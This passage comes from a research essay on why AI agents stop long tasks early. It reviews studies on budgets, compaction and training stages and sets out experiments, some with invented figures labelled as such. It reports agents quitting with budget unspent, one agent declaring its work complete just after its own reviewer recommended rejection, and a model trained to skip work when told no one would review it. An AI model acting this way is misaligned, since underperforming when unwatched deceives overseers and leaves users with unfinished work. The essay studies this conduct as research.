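*Explore More, Drift Less* includes a partial test. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. The training limits were 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens, and a run that reached the turn limit without solving the task scored zero. For the final evaluation, they raised the limits to 100 turns and about 61,000 tokens.

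| Model | Tasks solved at training limits | Tasks solved at higher limits |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8% | 32.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 79.5% | 83.2% |

The trained model gained fewer points from the higher limits, but it also had fewer failures left to fix. The higher limits removed about 18% of its failures and 12% of the untrained model's. If training had taught it to finish by turn 50 whatever the limit, the extra turns would not have helped.

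But the researchers also lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a model's token choices less random, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the limits. The whole gain could also come from a few runs that used to hit turn 50, while others still stopped too soon. Training runs had averaged 42.5 turns, fairly close to the limit, but the paper doesn't report where runs ended after the limit was raised. The result is mild evidence against a rigid habit, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one.

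The harness can also preserve the effect of a training limit. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had one model propose changes to a coding agent's tools and automatic messages while the agent was learning. They kept a change only if it raised the pass rate or the share of rollouts usable for training and lowered neither. The changes they kept included messages reminding the agent to reserve steps for checking and submitting its patch.

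Such a reminder helps most when the limit is tight. If it appears after a fixed number of turns and stays in the harness when the limit rises, it could prompt the agent to wrap up too soon, even if the model has no tendency to do so. Removing all the added tools and messages lowered scores by up to 7.7 percentage points, so on balance they helped this agent. The paper doesn't isolate the reminder's effect, and it measures success rather than early stops.

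### Adding compaction

With compaction, filling the context window no longer ends the run, so the agent has much less reason to finish before the window fills. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with compaction. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remained in the window, the agent summarised its history and continued. Both the work and the summaries received the reward for the final result.

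A rollout could compact its context at most three times, so an agent with a 64,000-token window still had a total limit of about 256,000 tokens. Trained this way, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 56.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, 5.5 percentage points more than the original model with compaction.

The study also trained a version in a single window without compaction, then tested it with and without compaction. This comparison can test whether a habit from training survives. If the agent still hurried to finish before its window filled, it would benefit little from compaction, which lets it continue past that point.

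But a small benefit could equally come from poor summaries, because this version had no practice writing them. In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the working agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries, and the score ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. So you can't tell from a pass rate whether an agent quit early or continued with poor summaries.

Run length isn't a reliable sign either. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (*RECAP*, 2026) trained an agent with a limit of 32,000 tokens and rewarded summaries that left its later behaviour unchanged. The agent scored more than four points higher on both a research benchmark and a coding benchmark than one trained on task success alone, and it made fewer tool calls. Its runs were shorter because it worked more efficiently.

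### Where the stops should cluster

If an agent learned to finish before its training window filled, it should become more likely to stop at each step as its history approaches the length of that window. This should happen at the same history length even when the deployed window is larger. For example, an agent trained in a window of 64,000 tokens and given 256,000 would abandon many long jobs at around 50,000 to 60,000 tokens. Jobs that fit comfortably into the training window would show little effect.

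A plain length penalty would not produce such a cluster, because token 60,000 reduces the reward by the same amount as token 20,000. With a length prior from pretraining, the chance of stopping at each token would fall as the text gets longer. If the agent responds to the limit it believes it has, the cluster should move when the harness displays a different limit, as Sonnet 4.5's behaviour seemed to when Cognition enabled the larger window.

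Compaction makes the prediction less certain. If an agent decides when to stop by the length of its visible history, each summary shortens that history, so the pressure to stop should fall and then build again. If it goes by the number of turns or the amount of work recorded in its notes, it might stop at the same point as it would without compaction.

A cluster near the training limit also wouldn't prove that the reward caused it, because a cap on the length of example runs could produce one too. Before supervised tuning, Song and colleagues removed every example run longer than 80,000 tokens or 100 turns, partly because such runs could exhaust the computers' memory.

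None of these studies counted early stops in the strict sense. Song and colleagues come closest. They report how many turns runs took and how many truncated runs had already succeeded, but they used the same turn limit in training and evaluation. *Explore More, Drift Less* raised the limit but reports only scores at the higher limit. The user's observation that Opus 4.6 stopped with most of its million tokens unused would fit a habit learned from much smaller training windows, but without token counts for those stops, there is no way to tell whether they clustered around a particular length.

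## Experiments that could separate the causes

Each proposed cause implies that some changes to a model's training or to the conditions of a run will affect when the model stops, and that others will not. The table gives examples.

| Cause | Should change the stop hazard | Should leave it roughly the same |
|---|---|---|
| Endings learned in pretraining | Adding or removing a passage that reads like a conclusion | A different stated budget |
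| Short or turn-ending examples | Retraining on longer runs; a reminder that no user is present | A larger context window after training |
| Believed context limit | A different displayed limit | A different real limit behind the same display |
| Lossy summary | Putting the full task list back | Displaying more room while the list is still missing |
| Misjudged progress | Showing which requirements still fail | More room, real or displayed |
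| Reward that favours stopping | Retraining without that incentive | Showing which requirements still fail |
| Zero reward for overflow | Retraining with a different overflow rule | A larger context window after training |

The last column matters because some changes make agents work longer whatever the cause. An emphatic order to keep going could lower the hazard in every row, so its success would do little to identify the cause. The table also treats each cause as acting alone, but a model with two of them could respond to the changes in both rows.

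### Stated and real budgets

The budget stated in an agent's prompt and the budget the harness enforces are separate settings, so an experimenter can vary one and keep the other fixed.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth when the limit doubled. Qwen3-32B moved its answer by only about one action. The harness enforced the limit stated in the prompt, so the stated and enforced limits doubled together.

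Another comparison in the same paper keeps the real limit at eight actions. When the prompt didn't mention the limit, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost always searched the broken source until the harness cut them off. When the prompt stated the limit and showed a countdown, they began to stop and answer deliberately, mostly on the last action. That prompt also warned that a missing answer counts as wrong, so the stated limit may not explain the whole change.

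In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hard research questions and varied only the maximum number of searches (10, 30 or 100), without telling it the limit. It made 7.87, 13.77 and 14.24 searches on average. The lowest cap evidently cut many runs short. Raising the cap from 30 to 100 increased the number of searches by only 3%, so the model itself ended nearly all the runs at those two caps. The researchers say it stopped because it believed it had a good enough answer or was stuck, and its context window was not full.

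Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, independently varied the token budget stated in the prompt and the limit enforced by the harness. Their agent repaired short programs, submitting a new version each turn and learning only how many hidden tests that version had passed. In one condition, the prompt stated a total budget of 1,532 tokens, but the harness let the run continue to about 40,000. The agent used 9,281 tokens on average, compared with 10,088 when the prompt gave no budget.

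| Experiment | Stated budget | Real budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, small models | 8, then 16 actions | 8, then 16 actions | Typical answer moved from action 8 to 16 |
| Liu and colleagues | None | 30, then 100 searches | 13.77, then 14.24 searches |
| Nabi and colleagues | None, then 1,532 tokens | About 40,000 tokens | 10,088, then 9,281 tokens |

The false budget in the last row caused practically no early stops. Of 544 runs with it, 121 reached the ceiling and, judging by the solve rate, only about seven others ended unsolved. Without it, 136 reached the ceiling and about eight others ended unsolved. But the harness kept asking for another program after each failure, and the model could end the run itself only by replying three times without code. An agent with a finish tool might react more strongly.

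The same experiment shows why any test that adds a sentence about the budget should also try a placebo sentence about something else. With a real cap of 1,532 tokens, the agent solved 53.5% of tasks when the prompt didn't mention the cap and 57.9% when it did, an apparent gain of 4.4 points. But it solved 60.7% when the prompt instead included an irrelevant sentence of similar length, saying that the task was one of a batch of evaluations. Announcing the cap did 2.8 points worse than this placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better.

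### Comparing stops at the same step

A rising stop hazard is easy to misread because, as a run continues, the text gets longer, failures accumulate and the remaining budget shrinks.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* compares search histories of the same length to test whether an agent stops because useless results pile up or because it follows a clock or a deadline. In one group, the agent had judged every result useless, while in the other it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The agent should answer more often in the first group if the pile-up makes it stop, and equally often in both if it follows a clock or a deadline.

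A simpler measure compares how often an agent answers after four or five failures in a row with how often it answers after one or two. This can mislead because it ignores which step the agent is on. A simulated agent that always stopped at the sixth action, regardless of the results, scored +0.50 on this measure but correctly scored zero when compared at equal steps. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern when told its budget, scoring +0.32 on the simpler measure and 0.00 at equal steps.

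Comparing runs of the same length would also help explain early stops in long coding jobs. Suppose an agent quits more often after 50,000 tokens. Among runs that have all reached that length, an experimenter could compare those with an unresolved failure to those without one. They could also compare runs where the agent has just written a progress report to runs where it is in the middle of an edit, which would test whether the model imitates the way reports end.

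### Telling a stopped agent to continue

Varying the budget shows whether the number affects when an agent stops, but not whether the agent could have done more, which is the third condition for an early stop. The obvious way to test that is to tell the agent to continue after it stops.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two runs where an experiment to separate the causes would have been useful. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of API credit. It could check what was left at any time and was encouraged to use it. One run spent just over a third of the credit and the other about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had recommended rejecting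 its paper.

The agents often checked their budgets, so a simple lack of information can't explain the unspent money. Kirgis and colleagues think, but didn't test, that agents learn from human data how long work takes and don't account for how much they can do in a few hours.

The six days included a 24-hour extension that the researchers granted after both agents submitted drafts. One agent used it to run a nine-hour experiment on a new method, which failed. The original papers' authors rejected both results, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have fixed the main flaws. Large unspent budgets alone therefore don't show that these agents stopped early in the strict sense.

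A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex program, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. This run changed both the model and the harness. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, the program had another model review the paper and then restarted the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol may be more persistent, but the run doesn't show how much it would have spent without those restarts.

Benchmark operators have used the same remedy by hand. PostTrainBench tests whether agents can train small language models within a time limit. According to a note on its leaderboard, which Kirgis and colleagues quote, GPT-5.5 was "manually prompted to continue each time it stopped before the time budget expired." This confirms that the model repeatedly stopped with time left, but without a score for each stop, we can't tell how much the extra work helped.

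Liu and colleagues automated the prompt. Each time the agent proposed an answer, their program sent a message saying the agent still had tool budget and should explore other sources. This continued until the agent had responded five times in a row without using a tool. Accuracy improved and then levelled off, so the agent had given at least some of its first answers too soon. But the message combined a fact about the budget with an instruction to keep working, and either could have caused the improvement.

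A better version would save the work at every stop and then randomly assign one of three messages: the remaining budget, an instruction to continue, or something neutral. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 100 saved versions pass. After an instruction to continue, 18 of the 80 that failed now pass, but 3 of the 20 that passed now fail. The pass rate rises by 15 points, and at least 18 of the 100 stops came too early. The other 62 failures remain ambiguous, because the agent might have succeeded with even more time.

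### Restoring missing details

An experimenter can test whether lossy summaries cause early stops by running several copies of an agent from a point just after compaction. One copy gets only the summary. Each of the others also gets either the full task list, irrelevant text of the same length, or a general reminder to be thorough. If missing information causes the early stops, only the task list should reduce them.

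In Kirgis and colleagues' two main runs, a bug in the harness crashed the agents' sessions, 14 times in one run and five times in the other. Each time, the program started a new session and pointed the agent to its project files. If lost context caused the unspent budgets, the run with more resets should have left more money unspent. It left slightly less, about 60% of its budget compared with nearly two-thirds in the other run. This is weak evidence, because there were only two runs and they had different research questions, but it doesn't favour lost context as the main cause.

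Restoring information may also have no effect because the agent doesn't act on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, the agents recognised 97–100% of a failing source's results as useless, yet most rarely stopped searching for that reason. The experimenters then wrote each judgment and a running count of useless results into the context, but the three small models still didn't stop according to the count. Having the harness remove the search tools after five useless results in a row was the only change that made every model stop in line with the evidence.

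This failure makes agents continue too long rather than stop early, but it matters for the test. If an agent still quits after the list is restored, the summary may also have been bad, which would be a second problem.

### A trigger is not an origin

If an agent finishes earlier when the prompt displays a smaller budget, the number triggers the stop, but the model could have learned that response at any stage of training. It could have learned it from pretraining documents such as essays written to a word limit, from example runs in which an agent wraps up as a countdown falls, or from a reward that gives zero to unfinished runs. Three models that each learned it from a different one of these sources could behave identically in every test that changes only the prompt.

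The switch to a larger displayed window for Sonnet 4.5 has the same limitation. Even if an agent ignores a stated budget, context limits during training could affect when it stops, because it may have learned to stop after a familiar amount of work.

Researchers can also measure a behaviour well enough and then attribute it to a training stage they never examined. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word analysis and got 326 words. When they added an instruction to be exhaustive and raised the sampling temperature, they got 988. A DeepSeek model's output rose from 130 words to 712. When they asked for at least eight challenges in AI alignment, GPT-4o listed five.

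Ma and Liu suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback taught the models to be brief, but they didn't compare checkpoints from before and after that training. They also point out that such feedback sometimes makes answers longer, so without details of the reward, their explanation could fit either shorter or longer answers. Short instruction-tuning examples would explain the 326 words equally well. Occasional omissions might too, since by the paper's calculation, a model that follows each of five instructions 90% of the time follows all five only 59% of the time.

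### One history, several checkpoints

Researchers can look for when a stopping habit appears by giving the same tasks to versions of a model saved at successive stages of training and measuring how long each one works. Differences in working time are hard to interpret if the versions reach different situations, as they did with Song and colleagues' coding agent. It took more turns after reinforcement learning than before it, but the later version may have continued because it had found more problems to fix, rather than because it was less inclined to stop in the same situation.

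Giving every checkpoint the same partial history avoids this. The experimenter saves a run partway through, has each checkpoint write the next turn perhaps 50 times, and counts how often that turn would end the run. The histories should come from several models, since a checkpoint may react oddly to text unlike its own. A few examples in the prompt would help base models, which don't know the tool format. Those examples also show the model when to stop, so every checkpoint should get them.

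Half of the histories should show finished work and half unfinished work. Comparing the two shows whether a later stage changed the model's judgement or the confidence it needs before it stops.

| Checkpoint (invented results) | Stops when finished | Stops when unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 80% | 10% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 30% |

The later checkpoint makes three times as many early stops, but it also recognises finished work more often. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates the two effects. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area below it. The ability to tell finished from unfinished work is

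*d′* = *z*(stops when finished) − *z*(stops when unfinished).

This gives 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 for the first checkpoint and 1.64 + 0.52 ≈ 2.17 for the second, almost the same. In this invented case, reinforcement learning left the model's judgement intact and made it more willing to stop. If the model had become worse at judging its progress, *d′* would have fallen.

Two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI suit this comparison. Tülu 3 includes checkpoints after supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, but it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are not public. OLMo 3 also includes its pretraining data and base checkpoints. Some OLMo 3 versions went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would show whether a habit of stopping early can appear without any instruction-tuning examples. Much of the reinforcement learning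 in both families used fairly short tasks such as mathematics problems, so a comparison could miss an effect that arises only from training on long agent jobs.

A clear jump in early stopping after one training stage identifies only the stage. Reinforcement learning introduces a reward, a set of tasks, a harness and a context limit all at once, so any of them could be responsible. A jump after supervised tuning could come from example runs by a teacher model whose own reward had taught it to stop early.

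*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tests Search-R1, a search agent trained with reinforcement learning, on a failing source. The agent answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. The paper reasonably concludes that this training didn't teach the agent to stop based on the evidence. But it doesn't test the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, so neither figure can be attributed to the reward.

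### Reading the expected length from inside a model

A model's internal activity contains information about how long its answer will be. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, use it to help servers group requests of similar length. Their method combines the internal states at all the tokens in a prompt into a single vector, giving token *i* the weight

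*w*ᵢ = *e*^(*H*ᵢ) / Σ *e*^(*H*ⱼ),

where *H*ᵢ measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Points where the text could go in many directions therefore count most. A small network then predicts the length from this vector. On a set of long texts, reasoning problems and reinforcement learning rollouts, the average error was about 111 tokens, compared with 146 for the best earlier method. A second version updates its estimate of the remaining length after every new token.

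Such a predictor could reveal a length habit before the habit ends a run. If it predicted 50,000 remaining tokens from an agent's internal state at the start of every job, large or small, that would suggest a habit. But the predictions would look the same whether the habit came from documents, example runs or reward, so they couldn't show which stage of training produced it.

The predictor may also be picking up how long an answer the request calls for, rather than the model's own inclination to stop. It predicted the lengths of logged answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2 with average errors of 87 and 68 tokens, respectively. Those models' internal states are not public, so the predictor must have relied on a different model's processing of the prompt. A different model can also represent what a request calls for, such as a shorter answer for a recipe than is usual for a report.

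Showing that the internal estimate affects stopping would require changing it during a run and checking whether the stop hazard changes. This would help explain how the finished model works, but finding out where the estimate came from would still require comparing checkpoints or retraining the model.

### Retraining with one thing changed

Retraining is the most direct way to test where early stopping comes from. Copies of a model start from the same checkpoint, train on the same tasks for the same number of updates, and differ only in the length penalty, the length of the example runs or how overflow is handled. *LongWriter* tested example length this way by capping its training examples, and the image experiment with two rewards for "DONE" tested reward, though neither involved long agent jobs.

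The copies should all face the same test conditions, with a large context window and no stated budget. Otherwise one copy could score higher because its habits from training happen to suit the test. Some tasks should be much longer than those in training, since users report the problem on tasks of that length.

A difference in skill could still distort the comparison. If a copy trained without a penalty solves more tasks, it has fewer unfinished tasks to stop on, and this alone lowers its share of early stops. The experimenter can avoid this by starting every copy from the same half-finished jobs, as *When May an Agent Stop?* did with its incomplete checkpoints.

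It is also hard to change one possible cause without affecting another. Without a length penalty, rollouts get longer, and more of them hit the context limit. If those rollouts get zero reward, the model may still learn to stop early, now because of the limit. The experimenter would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the penalty had not caused the early stops.

### A factorial design with invented results

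A factorial experiment deals with this by training a copy for every combination of settings. With three settings that each have two values, that means eight combinations:

- a length penalty, or none;
- short example runs only, or a mix that includes long ones;
- zero reward when a rollout fills the window, or compaction so that it can continue.

The grader gives partial credit in all eight, because otherwise a context limit would give the model no reason to hand in unfinished work. The table gives hypothetical figures for the share of test runs in which the model would stop early under each of five explanations.

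| Penalty | Short examples | Zero for overflow | Penalty alone | Examples alone | Penalty and examples both needed | Penalty or overflow enough | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| No | No | Yes | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
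| No | Yes | No | 10% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Yes | No | No | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| No | No | No | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The first row is the unchanged model, and its result fits every explanation. The next three rows change one setting at a time. They are enough to identify a penalty or short examples acting alone, but not to distinguish the last two explanations, which both predict 40% in all three. An experimenter who ran only these tests could conclude that none of the settings mattered, even if the penalty and the overflow rule were each sufficient to cause the problem.

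The sixth row separates them by removing both the penalty and the overflow rule. If either one alone is enough to cause the extra early stops, the rate falls to 10% only when both are gone. Removing the penalty then has no effect while overflow still earns zero, but it cuts early stops by 30 points once the overflow rule is removed. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of removing the penalty depends on whether the overflow rule is in place.

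The penalty and the examples could interact in the opposite way. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in some rollouts. If long examples have taught the model to continue until the work is done, it may almost never stop early during training, leaving the penalty few early stops to reward. Changing either setting would then solve the problem, and the two contributions would again add up to more than the total.

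The results in the last column would suggest a cause that all eight copies share, which could be pretraining, poor judgement of progress or the partial grader. A further experiment could vary the grader. Real results would be messier than any of these columns because several settings would each have some effect.

Such an experiment also needs several training runs per combination, since two copies trained in the same way can differ by chance. Suppose the early-stopping rate has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across copies with identical settings. With three copies per combination and 100 test jobs each, the standard error around a 40% rate is about 5.4 points. Using 1,000 jobs each would reduce it only to about 4.7, so money is better spent on more training runs. Three copies per combination already requires 24 runs, which is probably affordable only with fairly small models.

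### Asking the model why it stopped

A model normally has no record of how training changed it, so asking it why it stops early is not a reliable substitute for an experiment, though it would take much less work. An answer that attributes stopping early to a length penalty may repeat a plausible theory from the training data. The answer also depends on how the question is worded. If a user asks whether the model was trying to save tokens, it may agree.

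Reports about the present situation are more useful, because researchers can compare them with behaviour. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* paused agents that were using a failing source and asked them to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered at once. It then deleted the question and reply so they couldn't affect the run. Llama-3.1-8B answered at once at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its estimates favoured doing so, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. For these small models, at least, stated beliefs were a poor guide to the next action.

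The timing of the estimate also matters. Igbinedion and colleagues asked for token estimates only after a model had finished. *BAGEN* (2026) asks for them during the run. Its prompt tells the agent how many turns it has completed, how many tokens each one used and the total limit. The agent then predicts whether it can finish and gives a range for the tokens it still needs. If it finishes, the experimenter can compare that range with the tokens it went on to use. If agents that overestimate the tokens they need also stop early more often afterwards, that would be better evidence that they stop because they misjudge their budget than an excuse given at the end.

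An agent's stated reason for stopping can also be tested. Suppose an agent says it stopped because it was running out of context. The experimenter could restart copies of the agent from just before the stop, show half of them that plenty of context remains, and give the other half an irrelevant message. If the stated reason is right, the first group should continue more often. If both groups stop equally often, the stated reason was probably not the real cause, or at least not the whole cause.

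### When tuning removes the behaviour

Developers can often reduce early stops with more training, but this doesn't show that the original training lacked whatever they added. Suppose one model stops halfway through jobs because of its pretraining data and another because of a length penalty. Training both on a thousand completed long jobs could fix both without showing which model had which cause. Likewise, the tuning by Igbinedion and colleagues on traces without signs of context anxiety suggests that training can change the habit, but not that the model learned it from similar examples.

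How much tuning a change requires might be more informative. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but lets only a small random share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. In a test for invented code execution in an open Qwen model, training 5% of the weights produced 64% as much of the behaviour as training all of them, while two comparison behaviours stayed at zero.

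Kane and colleagues also tried the method on laziness. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B to complete only some items on a list when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer, and compared it with a version without this habit. The lazy version generally learned to skip items more readily, but the gap was widest when they trained 10–50% of the weights, a larger share than most other behaviours needed. When they trained only 5%, all five of their specially trained models struggled to learn laziness, including the one that already had it. The researchers suspect that the list format made laziness harder to learn than behaviours expressed in ordinary prose.

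One could try to teach laziness to each checkpoint of an open model and see when it becomes easier. This might detect a tendency before it shows up in ordinary runs. But a behaviour can be easy to teach because the model has practised it, because it resembles something else the model does, or because the examples are simple. If the ease of teaching changed suddenly after reinforcement learning, retraining from the previous checkpoint with a different reward could test whether the reward was responsible.
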